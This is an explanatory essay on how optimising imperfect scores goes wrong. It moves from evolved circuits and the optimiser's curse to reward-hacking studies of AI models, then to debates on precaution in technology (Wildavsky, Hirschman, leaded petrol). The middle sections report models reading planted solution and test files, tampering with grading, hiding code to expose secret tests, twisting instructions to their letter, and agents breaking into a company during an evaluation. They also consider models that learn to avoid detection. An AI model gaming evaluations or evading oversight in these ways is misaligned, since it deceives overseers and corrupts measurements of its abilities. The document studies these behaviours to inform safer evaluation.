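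The collection does support the more limited claim that capable researchers repeatedly failed to foresee what would score highest, even on small problems they had defined themselves. Their mistakes hurt nobody because the creatures that fell over were simulated.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Search can also exploit physical effects that a designer would exclude. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a 10-by-10 square of cells on a computer chip, each performing a simple logical operation. The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeated, and many people thought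 the task impossible.

A string of 1,800 ones and zeros described each circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possibilities. Thompson's computer tested 50 circuits per generation on the real chip, for five seconds each, and had found one that worked perfectly by about generation 4,100. After 5,000 generations it had tested only about 250,000 circuits.

The search depended on feedback. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. He then rewarded the difference between the average voltages for the two tones, so that a slight improvement earned a slightly higher score. He also had to adjust the formula because circuits that merely copied the input to the output scored above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

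Only 32 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not understand it. The search only compared scores, so it needed no such restrictions and could use interactions that an engineer would have ruled out. The resulting circuit was remarkably compact, but nobody could predict where it would keep working.

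Later accounts often exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved and made small errors when the chip was clearly outside that range. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its performance dropped by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored it. He did not try it on a second chip in this experiment. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that tolerated these differences would score well. A designer who can't foresee which conditions matter can at least vary many of them during the search.

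### Choosing the best of a thousand

The same problem arises without evolution, whenever somebody picks the highest-scoring option from a long list. Suppose a drug company tests 1,000 compounds. Each has a true value *V*, but the company sees only a score *U*, which also contains an error *X*:

*U = V + X*

Let *V* and *X* be independent, and let both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from such a curve is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out than the true values, with a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. To estimate the winner's true value, the company should multiply its score by the share of the variation that is real:

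*expected V = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))*

Here the share is one half, so the winner is worth about 2.3.

Decision theorists call this disappointment the optimiser's curse. It occurs even though the test is right on average, because an error that raises a compound's score makes that compound more likely to be chosen. A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of it, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too harsh for this example, because a compound chosen at random would be worth 0 on average and even a perfect test would have found one worth only 3.24.

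The outcome is worse if the test has a flaw that gives a few options falsely high scores. Suppose each compound has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a fluorescent dye, which the machine scores as 10 even though it is worthless as a drug.

| Compounds tested | Average value of the winner, no dyes | Chance that a dye wins | Average value of the winner, with dyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
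| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A chemist who picked compounds at random would mistakenly choose a dye once in 1,000 picks, but picking the winner of a search through 10,000 compounds would lead to that mistake almost every time.

Mild optimisation clearly helps, as the same table shows. Testing 100 compounds is much better than testing none, and the winner's average value falls only when the search goes further. With 1,000 compounds, the company would do better to pick at random from the 100 highest scorers, which gives an average value of about 1.2 instead of 0.8. Better still, a chemist could look at the winner, recognise the dye and take the next compound, which restores the value to about 2.3. The researchers whose creatures "jumped" by somersaulting also discovered the problem by watching them.

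But the company can't see the true values. The winning score keeps rising as it scores more compounds, so the company can't tell from the scores when to stop. It has to measure the true value of some winners another way, which works only if somebody can recognise a bad winner.

### When the error has a heavy tail

In the example without dyes, more searching always helped a little. Whether this is true in general depends on how common extreme errors are. Taleb and colleagues' distinction between fat and thin tails, which mathematicians usually call heavy and light, applies to errors too. With a heavy tail, a large total usually comes from one extreme value. If two strangers own ten billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. An error *X* has a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every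 *t* > 0,

*eᵗˣ × P(X > x) → ∞* as *x* grows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how errors in a score affect a search for high scores when the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the result falls back to that of a random choice, because almost every top score comes from an enormous error. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

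This reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of the true value. Suppose a test rates very good and very bad compounds exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Even if those errors have light tails and average zero, the highest scores will go to mediocre compounds.

AI companies know that the scores they use in training are imperfect. When they train a language model on human approval, they usually make it maximise the average score minus a penalty:

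*average U − β × D*

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to limit any loss of quality by keeping the model close to the original.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model has a 1/*t*³ chance of producing an answer that scores above *t*. A new model could score above 1,000 on one answer in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1 or more, with a *D* of only about 0.013. If it instead scored above a million on one answer in a million, the average would rise by at least as much, with a *D* of about 0.00003. The average score can therefore rise as far as one likes while the penalty approaches zero, even though nearly all the answers are no better than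 before.

This proof shows what could happen. But when Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available programs that score answers for training, the scores seemed to have light tails, and a deliberate search for extreme scores found only modest ones. The researchers add that a developer can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the scores, though a cap has drawbacks where extreme results matter. For example, a program that trades shares would treat all losses beyond the cap as equally bad.

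Experiments support a less dramatic decline. As Kwa and colleagues recount, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that when a model is trained too hard to score well on an imperfect scoring program, its true performance starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with unusually large scoring errors also tended to be bad. Shapira and colleagues' result on sycophancy fits this, since choosing from more candidate answers made the final answers worse on questions where the scores favoured flattery.

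### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game without finishing the course. Language models can now write and run programs, which gives them many more ways to hack rewards, and researchers have begun to count how often they do.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added an "admin" folder to 89 programming tasks to tempt AI models to cheat. The folder contained the correct solution and the tests that would grade the answer, and software recorded whether the model opened these files. They ran five models on the tasks with no warning and with four warnings that ranged from vague to explicit.

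With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the researchers told it not to open solution or test files, it never opened them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, 59.8% with the vague warning, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

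The figures without a warning may overstate the problem. A note in the folder described the files but did not forbid opening them, so a model might have taken them for legitimate help. On one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it. Roth and colleagues point out that the vague warning is more realistic, because a designer who has missed a flaw can't name it in the instructions. The figures are also too low in one respect, because the software recorded only the planted cheats and not any that the models found for themselves.

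Cheating rates vary widely between tests, so a single figure for how often a model cheats means little without a description of the temptation. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two tests from 2025. In ImpossibleBench, a model can pass only by violating the task's instructions, and the four models did so in 78–100% of the tasks. In EvilGenie, they cheated in 2% or less. Of the four, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cheated most often in the tasks with the planted folder and least often in ImpossibleBench.

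*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading function. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of cheating cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

### One model, three scores

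Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

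The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which were already scarce. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

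METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's organisms are a small example of how that could happen. But a model that had improved would also misbehave less, so researchers can't tell which has happened from a lower rate of detected cheating alone. They would need other evidence, such as a test for faults they planted themselves.

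### Are learned systems adversaries?

Critics of the comparison with computer security say that a language model is not a burglar. The evidence partly supports them. A notice would not deter a burglar, but most of the models cheated less as the instructions became clearer. An explicit instruction completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating in the test with the planted folder. On another task, the same model was given only a vague warning and still wrote that it would not use leaked answers.

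Others followed the letter of an instruction but not its purpose. On one task, after Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents, the model noted that it had already run the programs inside and reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction only prohibited reading. Roth and colleagues also cite the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, so developers cannot assume that clear instructions will ensure good behaviour.

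The comparison fits the training process better than it fits the trained model. Training changes a model in whatever direction raises its score, whether or not the model has aims of its own. The search that produced Thompson's circuit found effects that no engineer had considered, even though the circuit had no aims. A designer choosing a training score therefore has good reason to think like a security expert and ask what else would score well. Training is also more limited than a human attacker, who can study a system and plan an attack that he has never tried. It can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces during training, so a loophole that the model never finds does no harm there.

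Yudkowsky concludes that people should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded. Taken strictly, this would rule out almost any training on an imperfect score, including the mild training that usually helps. A more practical version is to put harmful options out of the search's reach. If a program can earn full marks by deleting the answer file, researchers can keep the file on another computer, so they don't have to predict whether the program will try.

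Such measures can work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. But models that hardly cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on versions where an honest solution was harder to find. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves under pressure should therefore include some tasks it can barely do.

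## What is the case for fixing problems as they appear?

Some writers think that the makers of a new technology should usually fix faults as they appear in use instead of searching for them at length beforehand. Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988), but he had set out much of it nine years earlier in a letter about Three Mile Island.

### Trial without error

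Four days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it called for a stricter attitude to risk. He thought that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. His argument against that rule runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't know everything a new technology will do until they have used it.
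2. A rule that demands this knowledge first therefore forbids anything new.
3. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones become safer because people find and fix the faults of the first.
4. With fewer trials, people find fewer faults, so more faults remain.
5. The rule therefore keeps technology more dangerous than it needs to be.

Wildavsky believed that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He was probably right, since early boilers often exploded. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon passed strict boiler rules, and American engineers published a national code in 1915. But people had been using steam engines for two centuries by then, and the workers who died had not chosen the boiler. Wildavsky wrote that pioneers suffer the harms of early development, but bystanders often do too.

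He also argued that guarding against every conceivable harm makes rare disasters worse. Small firms can't afford the precautions, so a few large organisations end up doing everything the same way. Suppose a country gets its electricity from ten different designs of power station, and each design has a 1% chance per year of a fault that shuts it down. The country loses 1% of its supply on average, but will practically never lose everything at once. If costly safety rules leave only one design, with a 0.2% chance of a fault, the average loss falls to a fifth, but the whole country loses power about once in 500 years. This is a good argument for variety but a weaker one against precaution, because a government could pay for several designs and inspect them all.

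Wildavsky also objected to officials who assess a risk and then add a safety margin. The assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so adding a margin counts those outcomes twice. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, describes how American regulators estimated the danger from a factory by imagining someone who lives within 200 metres of it for 70 years, never goes indoors and gets cancer as easily as specially bred laboratory animals. If five assumptions each triple the estimate, the result is 243 times too high. Such margins are useful when nobody knows the true values, but officials should add them once and openly.

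### The exception for large-scale harm

Wildavsky wanted to guard in advance against the most likely harms and the most dangerous ones, and to deal with the rest as they came. He thought that leaving everything to be corrected after the fact would produce more failures than people could respond to. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever threatened to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety* he defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid big ones, which doesn't justify a trial whose first error could be enormous.

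This exception is sensible, but applying it takes foresight. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, successful anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. They think this knowledge is often impossible to get. But deciding which harms are among the most dangerous requires knowing at least what harms to expect and roughly how likely they are.

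### Does wealth make people safer?

Resilience depends on resources that people can use for any purpose, such as money, knowledge and organisation. A hospital with spare beds and trained staff can treat victims of an accident that nobody imagined. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that growth supplies these resources, and that people in rich industrial countries live longer despite their chemicals and reactors. Between the early 1900s and 2003, the yearly American death rate from tuberculosis fell from 185 to 0.3 per 100,000 people, and the rate from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88%. They also cite the lawyer Peter Huber's calculation that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

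If wealth makes people safer, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that one American dies for every $15 million that regulations cost. At that rate, a $300 million rule that prevents ten deaths would cause twenty others.

The estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic. Good health raises income, which explains some of the link between the two. Money spent on safety also becomes income for the people who make guard rails or test drugs. And wealth doesn't prevent disease by itself. American deaths from typhoid almost disappeared partly because cities decided to filter and chlorinate their water. Wealth is still a good way to deal with harms that nobody expects, as long as it doesn't come from a technology that creates larger ones.

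### What engineers learn from collapsed bridges

The American engineer Henry Petroski argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that engineering advances through failure. A bridge that stands has been strong enough for its loads so far, but engineers can't tell from that alone whether it is far stronger than necessary or close to breaking. A collapse shows where the limit was and often reveals a cause the designers had overlooked. Petroski also warned that success leads to failure, because each bridge that stands encourages designers to make the next one longer, lighter or cheaper.

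The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the standard example. It opened in July 1940 with an unusually slender deck, and four months later a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted it apart. Engineers then began testing models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

Petroski's own history suggests that trial and error has a weakness, because engineers can forget what they learned from failures. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his decks against wind. Later designers forgot the danger because newer bridges had stood. In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker noticed that major bridge disasters had happened about every 30 years since 1847. Petroski thought this might be roughly how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another.

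Petroski described a design as a hypothesis that engineers test by trying to work out how it would break. This is deliberate anticipation, and engineers can use collapsed bridges as evidence for it. His work therefore supports studying failure before use more than it supports building something and waiting to see what happens. But Roebling could study old wrecks only because other people's bridges had already fallen, and a new technology may have no earlier failures to study.

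### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every option. If people must avoid every action that might do serious harm, they must often avoid inaction for the same reason. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they pay attention to some risks and overlook others, especially the risks of leaving things as they are.

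Chlorine in drinking water, for example, reacts with other substances to form chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Wildavsky and Wildavsky put the resulting risk at about 0.01 deaths a year per 100,000 people, assuming that no dose is completely safe. But a city that bans chlorine because it might cause cancer exposes people to diseases such as typhoid, which killed about 27 Americans per 100,000 each year in the early 1900s.

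Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, reply that critics have attacked a version of the principle that nobody holds. They found no authoritative statement of it that demands action without any evidence of a hazard. They recommend specifying which threats the principle covers, how much evidence it requires, what kind of action it calls for, and whether that action is compulsory. They also suggest ignoring risks whose probability is below a set threshold, much as Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as zero. Regulators would then need to know only that the probability was below the threshold, not its exact value.

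These limits answer the objection when one of the risks is far-fetched, but not in the case of chlorine, where there is evidence of harm both from using it and from not using it. A yearly risk of 0.01 per 100,000 adds up to about seven in a million over 70 years, which is above the one-in-a-million lifetime threshold that American regulators have used for factory emissions. A city that applied this threshold to chlorine alone would have to act against it.

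Sandin and colleagues answer that the principle leads to greater risks only when people frame the choice too narrowly. The city should therefore also consider typhoid, which was more than 2,000 times as deadly. This is the right solution, but it comes almost entirely from comparing the two death rates, and the principle adds little. Precaution adds more when a possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions in some such cases.

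### The freedom to innovate

The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He argues that people should count the benefits lost to a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents. If regulators delay a genetically modified crop, for example, they should count the harvests that farmers miss. More also wants people to give known threats priority over hypothetical ones.

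The case for counting lost benefits is hard to dispute. Putting the burden of proof on critics is more debatable, because it affects who looks for faults. A chemical company has the samples, the formula and the laboratory, while the people who live near its plant usually have none of them. If the neighbours must prove harm before anyone can restrict the plant, the company has a reason not to investigate. A rule could avoid this by making the company do the tests and requiring critics to justify a ban with the results.

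The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general case for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge, so every evil they could in principle prevent comes from a lack of knowledge. Nobody can predict a discovery in detail without having already made it. Forecasts of disaster therefore tend to include future problems without the solutions people will find for them. Deutsch regards the precautionary principle as a form of pessimism that slows the growth of knowledge and leaves people helpless against dangers that would come anyway, such as an asteroid or a new disease.

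Deutsch's argument shows that a problem has a solution, but not that someone will find it in time. He knows this and does not promise success. Timing matters for a fast technology, because a harm could become irreversible after two years when the solution takes five to find. His point that new knowledge is unpredictable also applies to dangers, since nobody can predict which new ones people will discover.

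### Safety as something people make

Jason Crawford, an American writer who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, regards safety as an achievement of progress, so he rejects the idea that people must choose between the two. People had to create clean water supplies, fireproof buildings and vaccines because nature does not provide them. On this view, better brakes make a car more advanced, and the engineer who designed them contributed as much to progress as the one who designed the engine.

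Crawford calls his attitude "solutionism". A solutionist admits that problems are serious and tries to solve them, while a complacent optimist denies them and a defeatist thinks nothing can be done. One of his examples is the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades because farmers were using up natural supplies of nitrogen fertiliser. Crookes wanted chemists to learn to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and within 15 years a German factory was doing so.

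Crawford uses the story to defend progress, but it is also an example of foresight. Crookes described the problem long before the harvests failed and said what kind of solution to look for. If people have to make safety, someone has to start before it is needed, and the only question is how early to start.

That question is harder when dangers arrive quickly. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how people can benefit from technology while also providing enough safety. He describes doubting whether he should keep working in science. He takes seriously the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 argument that there is no cure for progress, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann expected people to survive through a long series of small, correct decisions, as they had before.

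Nielsen agrees that people have coped surprisingly well so far. He says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if he did not expect AI far more capable than people to make new dangers appear faster. He also points out that the danger of a technology depends on what people invented before it. A missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists, and a virus is less dangerous to people who are already immune. Someone who is optimistic about technology can therefore still want defenses to be developed first.

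### The Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners sometimes do better when they fail to foresee trouble. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from one kind of bamboo. A few years later the bamboo flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The dead bamboo fell apart on its way down the river, and the new shoots needed years to grow. The managers imported pulp, organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the country and began to test other fast-growing plants.

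Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had known about the bamboo, because they would have underestimated their ability to cope. People can't count on creativity before it has happened, so they avoid tasks that obviously need it. They take on such a task only if they also underestimate its difficulty, and the two errors may cancel out. He called this the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

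The difficulties also mustn't appear too early, because people who have invested money, time and reputation will work hard to save a project they would have abandoned if the same trouble had come in the first month. Collingridge worried about this kind of commitment because it makes a technology hard to give up when it turns out to be harmful.

Hirschman himself warned that people have to be rather lucky for the problems they stumble into to be solvable. He regarded the Hiding Hand as a crutch for planners who lack confidence, and hoped they would soon learn to take risks knowingly.

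### Testing the Hiding Hand

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, reports in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* that Hirschman admitted in private to stressing unexpected successes. Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. He compared each project's actual construction cost with the estimate, and its use in the first year with the forecast. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs exceed their estimate.

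They usually fell short instead. The average railway cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. In about 80% of projects, any extra benefit did not make up for the extra cost. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark was one of the exceptions. Its costs were 45% above the estimate, but its benefits were 90% above.

Flyvbjerg also checked whether planners had learned from their mistakes. Among 1,271 projects with known costs and opening years, he found no clear change in cost overruns over more than 80 years. In a smaller set of 327, overruns fell by about 0.5% a year. These findings are evidence against the idea that experience corrects errors automatically. Planners may have had little reason to learn, since a low estimate helps them get approval.

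Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objects that Hirschman offered an insight into how people behave, which a large statistical sample can't capture. This is a fair defence of the mill story, but it doesn't support the claim that people "typically" take on tasks in this way, because that claim is about frequency.

Lavagnon Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, argues that Flyvbjerg tested a straw man because he ignored unintended effects and the costs and benefits over a project's whole life. Ika analysed 161 World Bank-financed projects and found the Hiding Hand more common than its opposite. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika had asked supervisors to recall how well their own projects went, and people tend to remember their own work favourably. He also objected that Ika counted scores of 1 to 3 as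 failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would tend to produce more successes than failures.

The complaint about memory is the stronger one. Ika found four times as many projects that were badly managed but turned out well as projects that failed on both counts. The uneven scale could not by itself produce that difference, because random answers would put 24% of projects in the first group (3/7 × 4/7) and 18% in the second (3/7 × 3/7). But only 3% of his projects failed on both counts, so the Hiding Hand appeared in only about 12% and was not typical even in the data most favourable to Hirschman.

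Flyvbjerg's test has weaknesses too. He reports the 80% for all 2,062 projects, but comparing cost and use within a project requires figures for both, which he had for only 327. A project can also miss its targets and still be worth building. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $200 million. If it costs $140 million and brings $170 million, it counts against Hirschman, although people are $30 million better off.

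Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, avoided some of these problems by estimating the overall economic value of 43 dams before and after construction. They found Hirschman's pattern in 33% of the dams, with gains of $11.3 billion, and its harmful opposite in 21%, with losses of $2.3 billion. All the dams were completed, and the World Bank had examined them before lending, so the result supports going ahead with some unknowns after a serious appraisal but doesn't show that planners would do well without one.

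### The cost of caution about nuclear power

After Three Mile Island, Wildavsky asked which other available source of energy was safer than nuclear power. He gave no figures, but in 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, and had caused about 4,900. Even if Chernobyl eventually causes 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe, as Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006, that is less than 1% of the deaths prevented.

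After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany and Japan closed nuclear reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal replaced much of the lost power in Germany, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that at least 1,280 people died in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 because higher electricity prices led households to use less heating. Radiation from the accident has killed very few people, if any, though the evacuation killed more than a thousand, many of them old or ill.

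All of these estimates compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that power companies would mostly have burned coal. They put the deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity at about 29 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so the cost of closing one depends mainly on what replaces it:

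| Replacement | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Coal | About 230 |
| Gas | About 22 |
| Clean energy or painless savings | Close to none |

The death rates are uncertain because nobody can identify which people coal smoke kills. Researchers infer the number of deaths from differences in death rates between more and less polluted places. Kharecha and Hansen also applied European figures to the whole world, although in many countries power stations are dirtier and people live closer to them.

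Even if the estimates are far off, they are a strong reason not to close working reactors while coal plants still run. They are much weaker evidence about how carefully engineers should design reactors. The low death rate comes from plants with containment buildings, backup pumps and trained operators, so it can't show that people would have been as safe without them. The figures also leave out the danger that civilian nuclear programmes will help more countries to build bombs, which has little effect in a typical year but could matter more than everything the calculation includes.

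### When nobody can correct the error

The deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its reactors were irreversible, but the survivors could still count them, build wind farms and advise other countries not to close their own reactors. Nobody could respond this way after a ruinous error. Wildavsky remarked that a second generation can't learn from the first if there was no first. He was referring to inventions that nobody dared to try, but learning is also impossible if the first generation's mistake means there is no second.

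The Hiding Hand is no use in such a case, because it relies on people finding solutions after the trouble has started. Hirschman illustrated his idea with Nietzsche's remark that whatever does not destroy him makes him stronger, which applies only to survivors. Deutsch's optimism has a similar limit. In a dialogue in *The Beginning of Infinity*, Socrates wonders whether the only moral rule is to avoid destroying the means of correcting mistakes. Anyone who accepts that rule has to find out in advance which mistakes would destroy those means.

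Sunstein's objection still holds when both options carry a risk of ruin. A country that gives up research on dangerous viruses may be less able to stop a natural plague, so it has to compare the two risks. Wealth and knowledge also remain useful, since only a rich society with advanced technology could deflect an asteroid. Petroski's method holds up best, because engineers can learn from the collapse of a model or of someone else's structure before one of their own fails.

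Wildavsky's case for variety needs the most revision, because variety makes things worse when any one failure can reach everyone. It helps when each failure stays where it starts. For example, using ten different power plant designs protects a country from losing all its electricity at once. But if independent teams each risk releasing something that nobody can stop, each additional team raises the chance of a release, just as each additional trial does.

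## How often were early warnings about technologies right?

Supporters of precaution often cite predicted disasters, and critics cite warnings that proved false. Neither set of examples shows how often warnings are right. Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new products and 50 of them do serious harm. Scientists had warned about 45 of those 50, but also about 190 of the harmless products. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that scientists had warned about 90% of them. But of the 235 warnings, only 45, or 19%, were right.

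Acting on every warning could still make sense. If precautions cost the same for each product and always work, they save money when the average harm costs more than about five times as much as the precautions for one product (235/45). To decide whether to heed warnings, people therefore need to know how often warnings are right and what each kind of mistake costs.

### Warnings that people ignored

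The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For the first volume, experts on each case described when the first credible warning came, what regulators did about it, what the consequences were and what others could learn. Every case in that volume was a missed warning. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none suitable. The collection is therefore good evidence about how people come to ignore warnings, but it can't show how often warnings are right.

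According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the 2001 volume, effective action often came years or decades after someone had identified the problem, and in some cases more than a century later. The length of the gap depends on what counts as action:

| Harm | First credible warning | First national limits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 (33 years) | 1999 (101 years) |
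| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 (51 years) | 1996 (74 years) |
| Gases that destroy ozone, United States | 1974 | 1978 (4 years) | 1996 (22 years) |

Sometimes the officials in charge never heard the warning, and sometimes they dismissed it for economic or political reasons. In other cases they failed to look for evidence and then treated its absence as reassuring. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government's early position depended on cows not passing the disease to their calves. Researchers did not begin to test this until 1989, and they eventually found that cows did pass it on.

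### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. The first warning came a year later, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger, since small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley answered that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

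In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died within about a week. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. The day after the fifth New Jersey death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests and concluded from them that the additive posed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had the right to approve the reports. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, complained that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

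The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that managers could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. Industry speakers replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that the nation needed the fuel. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, thought that 27 months of sales without reported poisonings proved the fuel safe.

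A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 men, including chauffeurs and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never continued the investigation, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. Robert Kehoe, who led most of this work, found lead even in workers who did not handle the additive and in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless.

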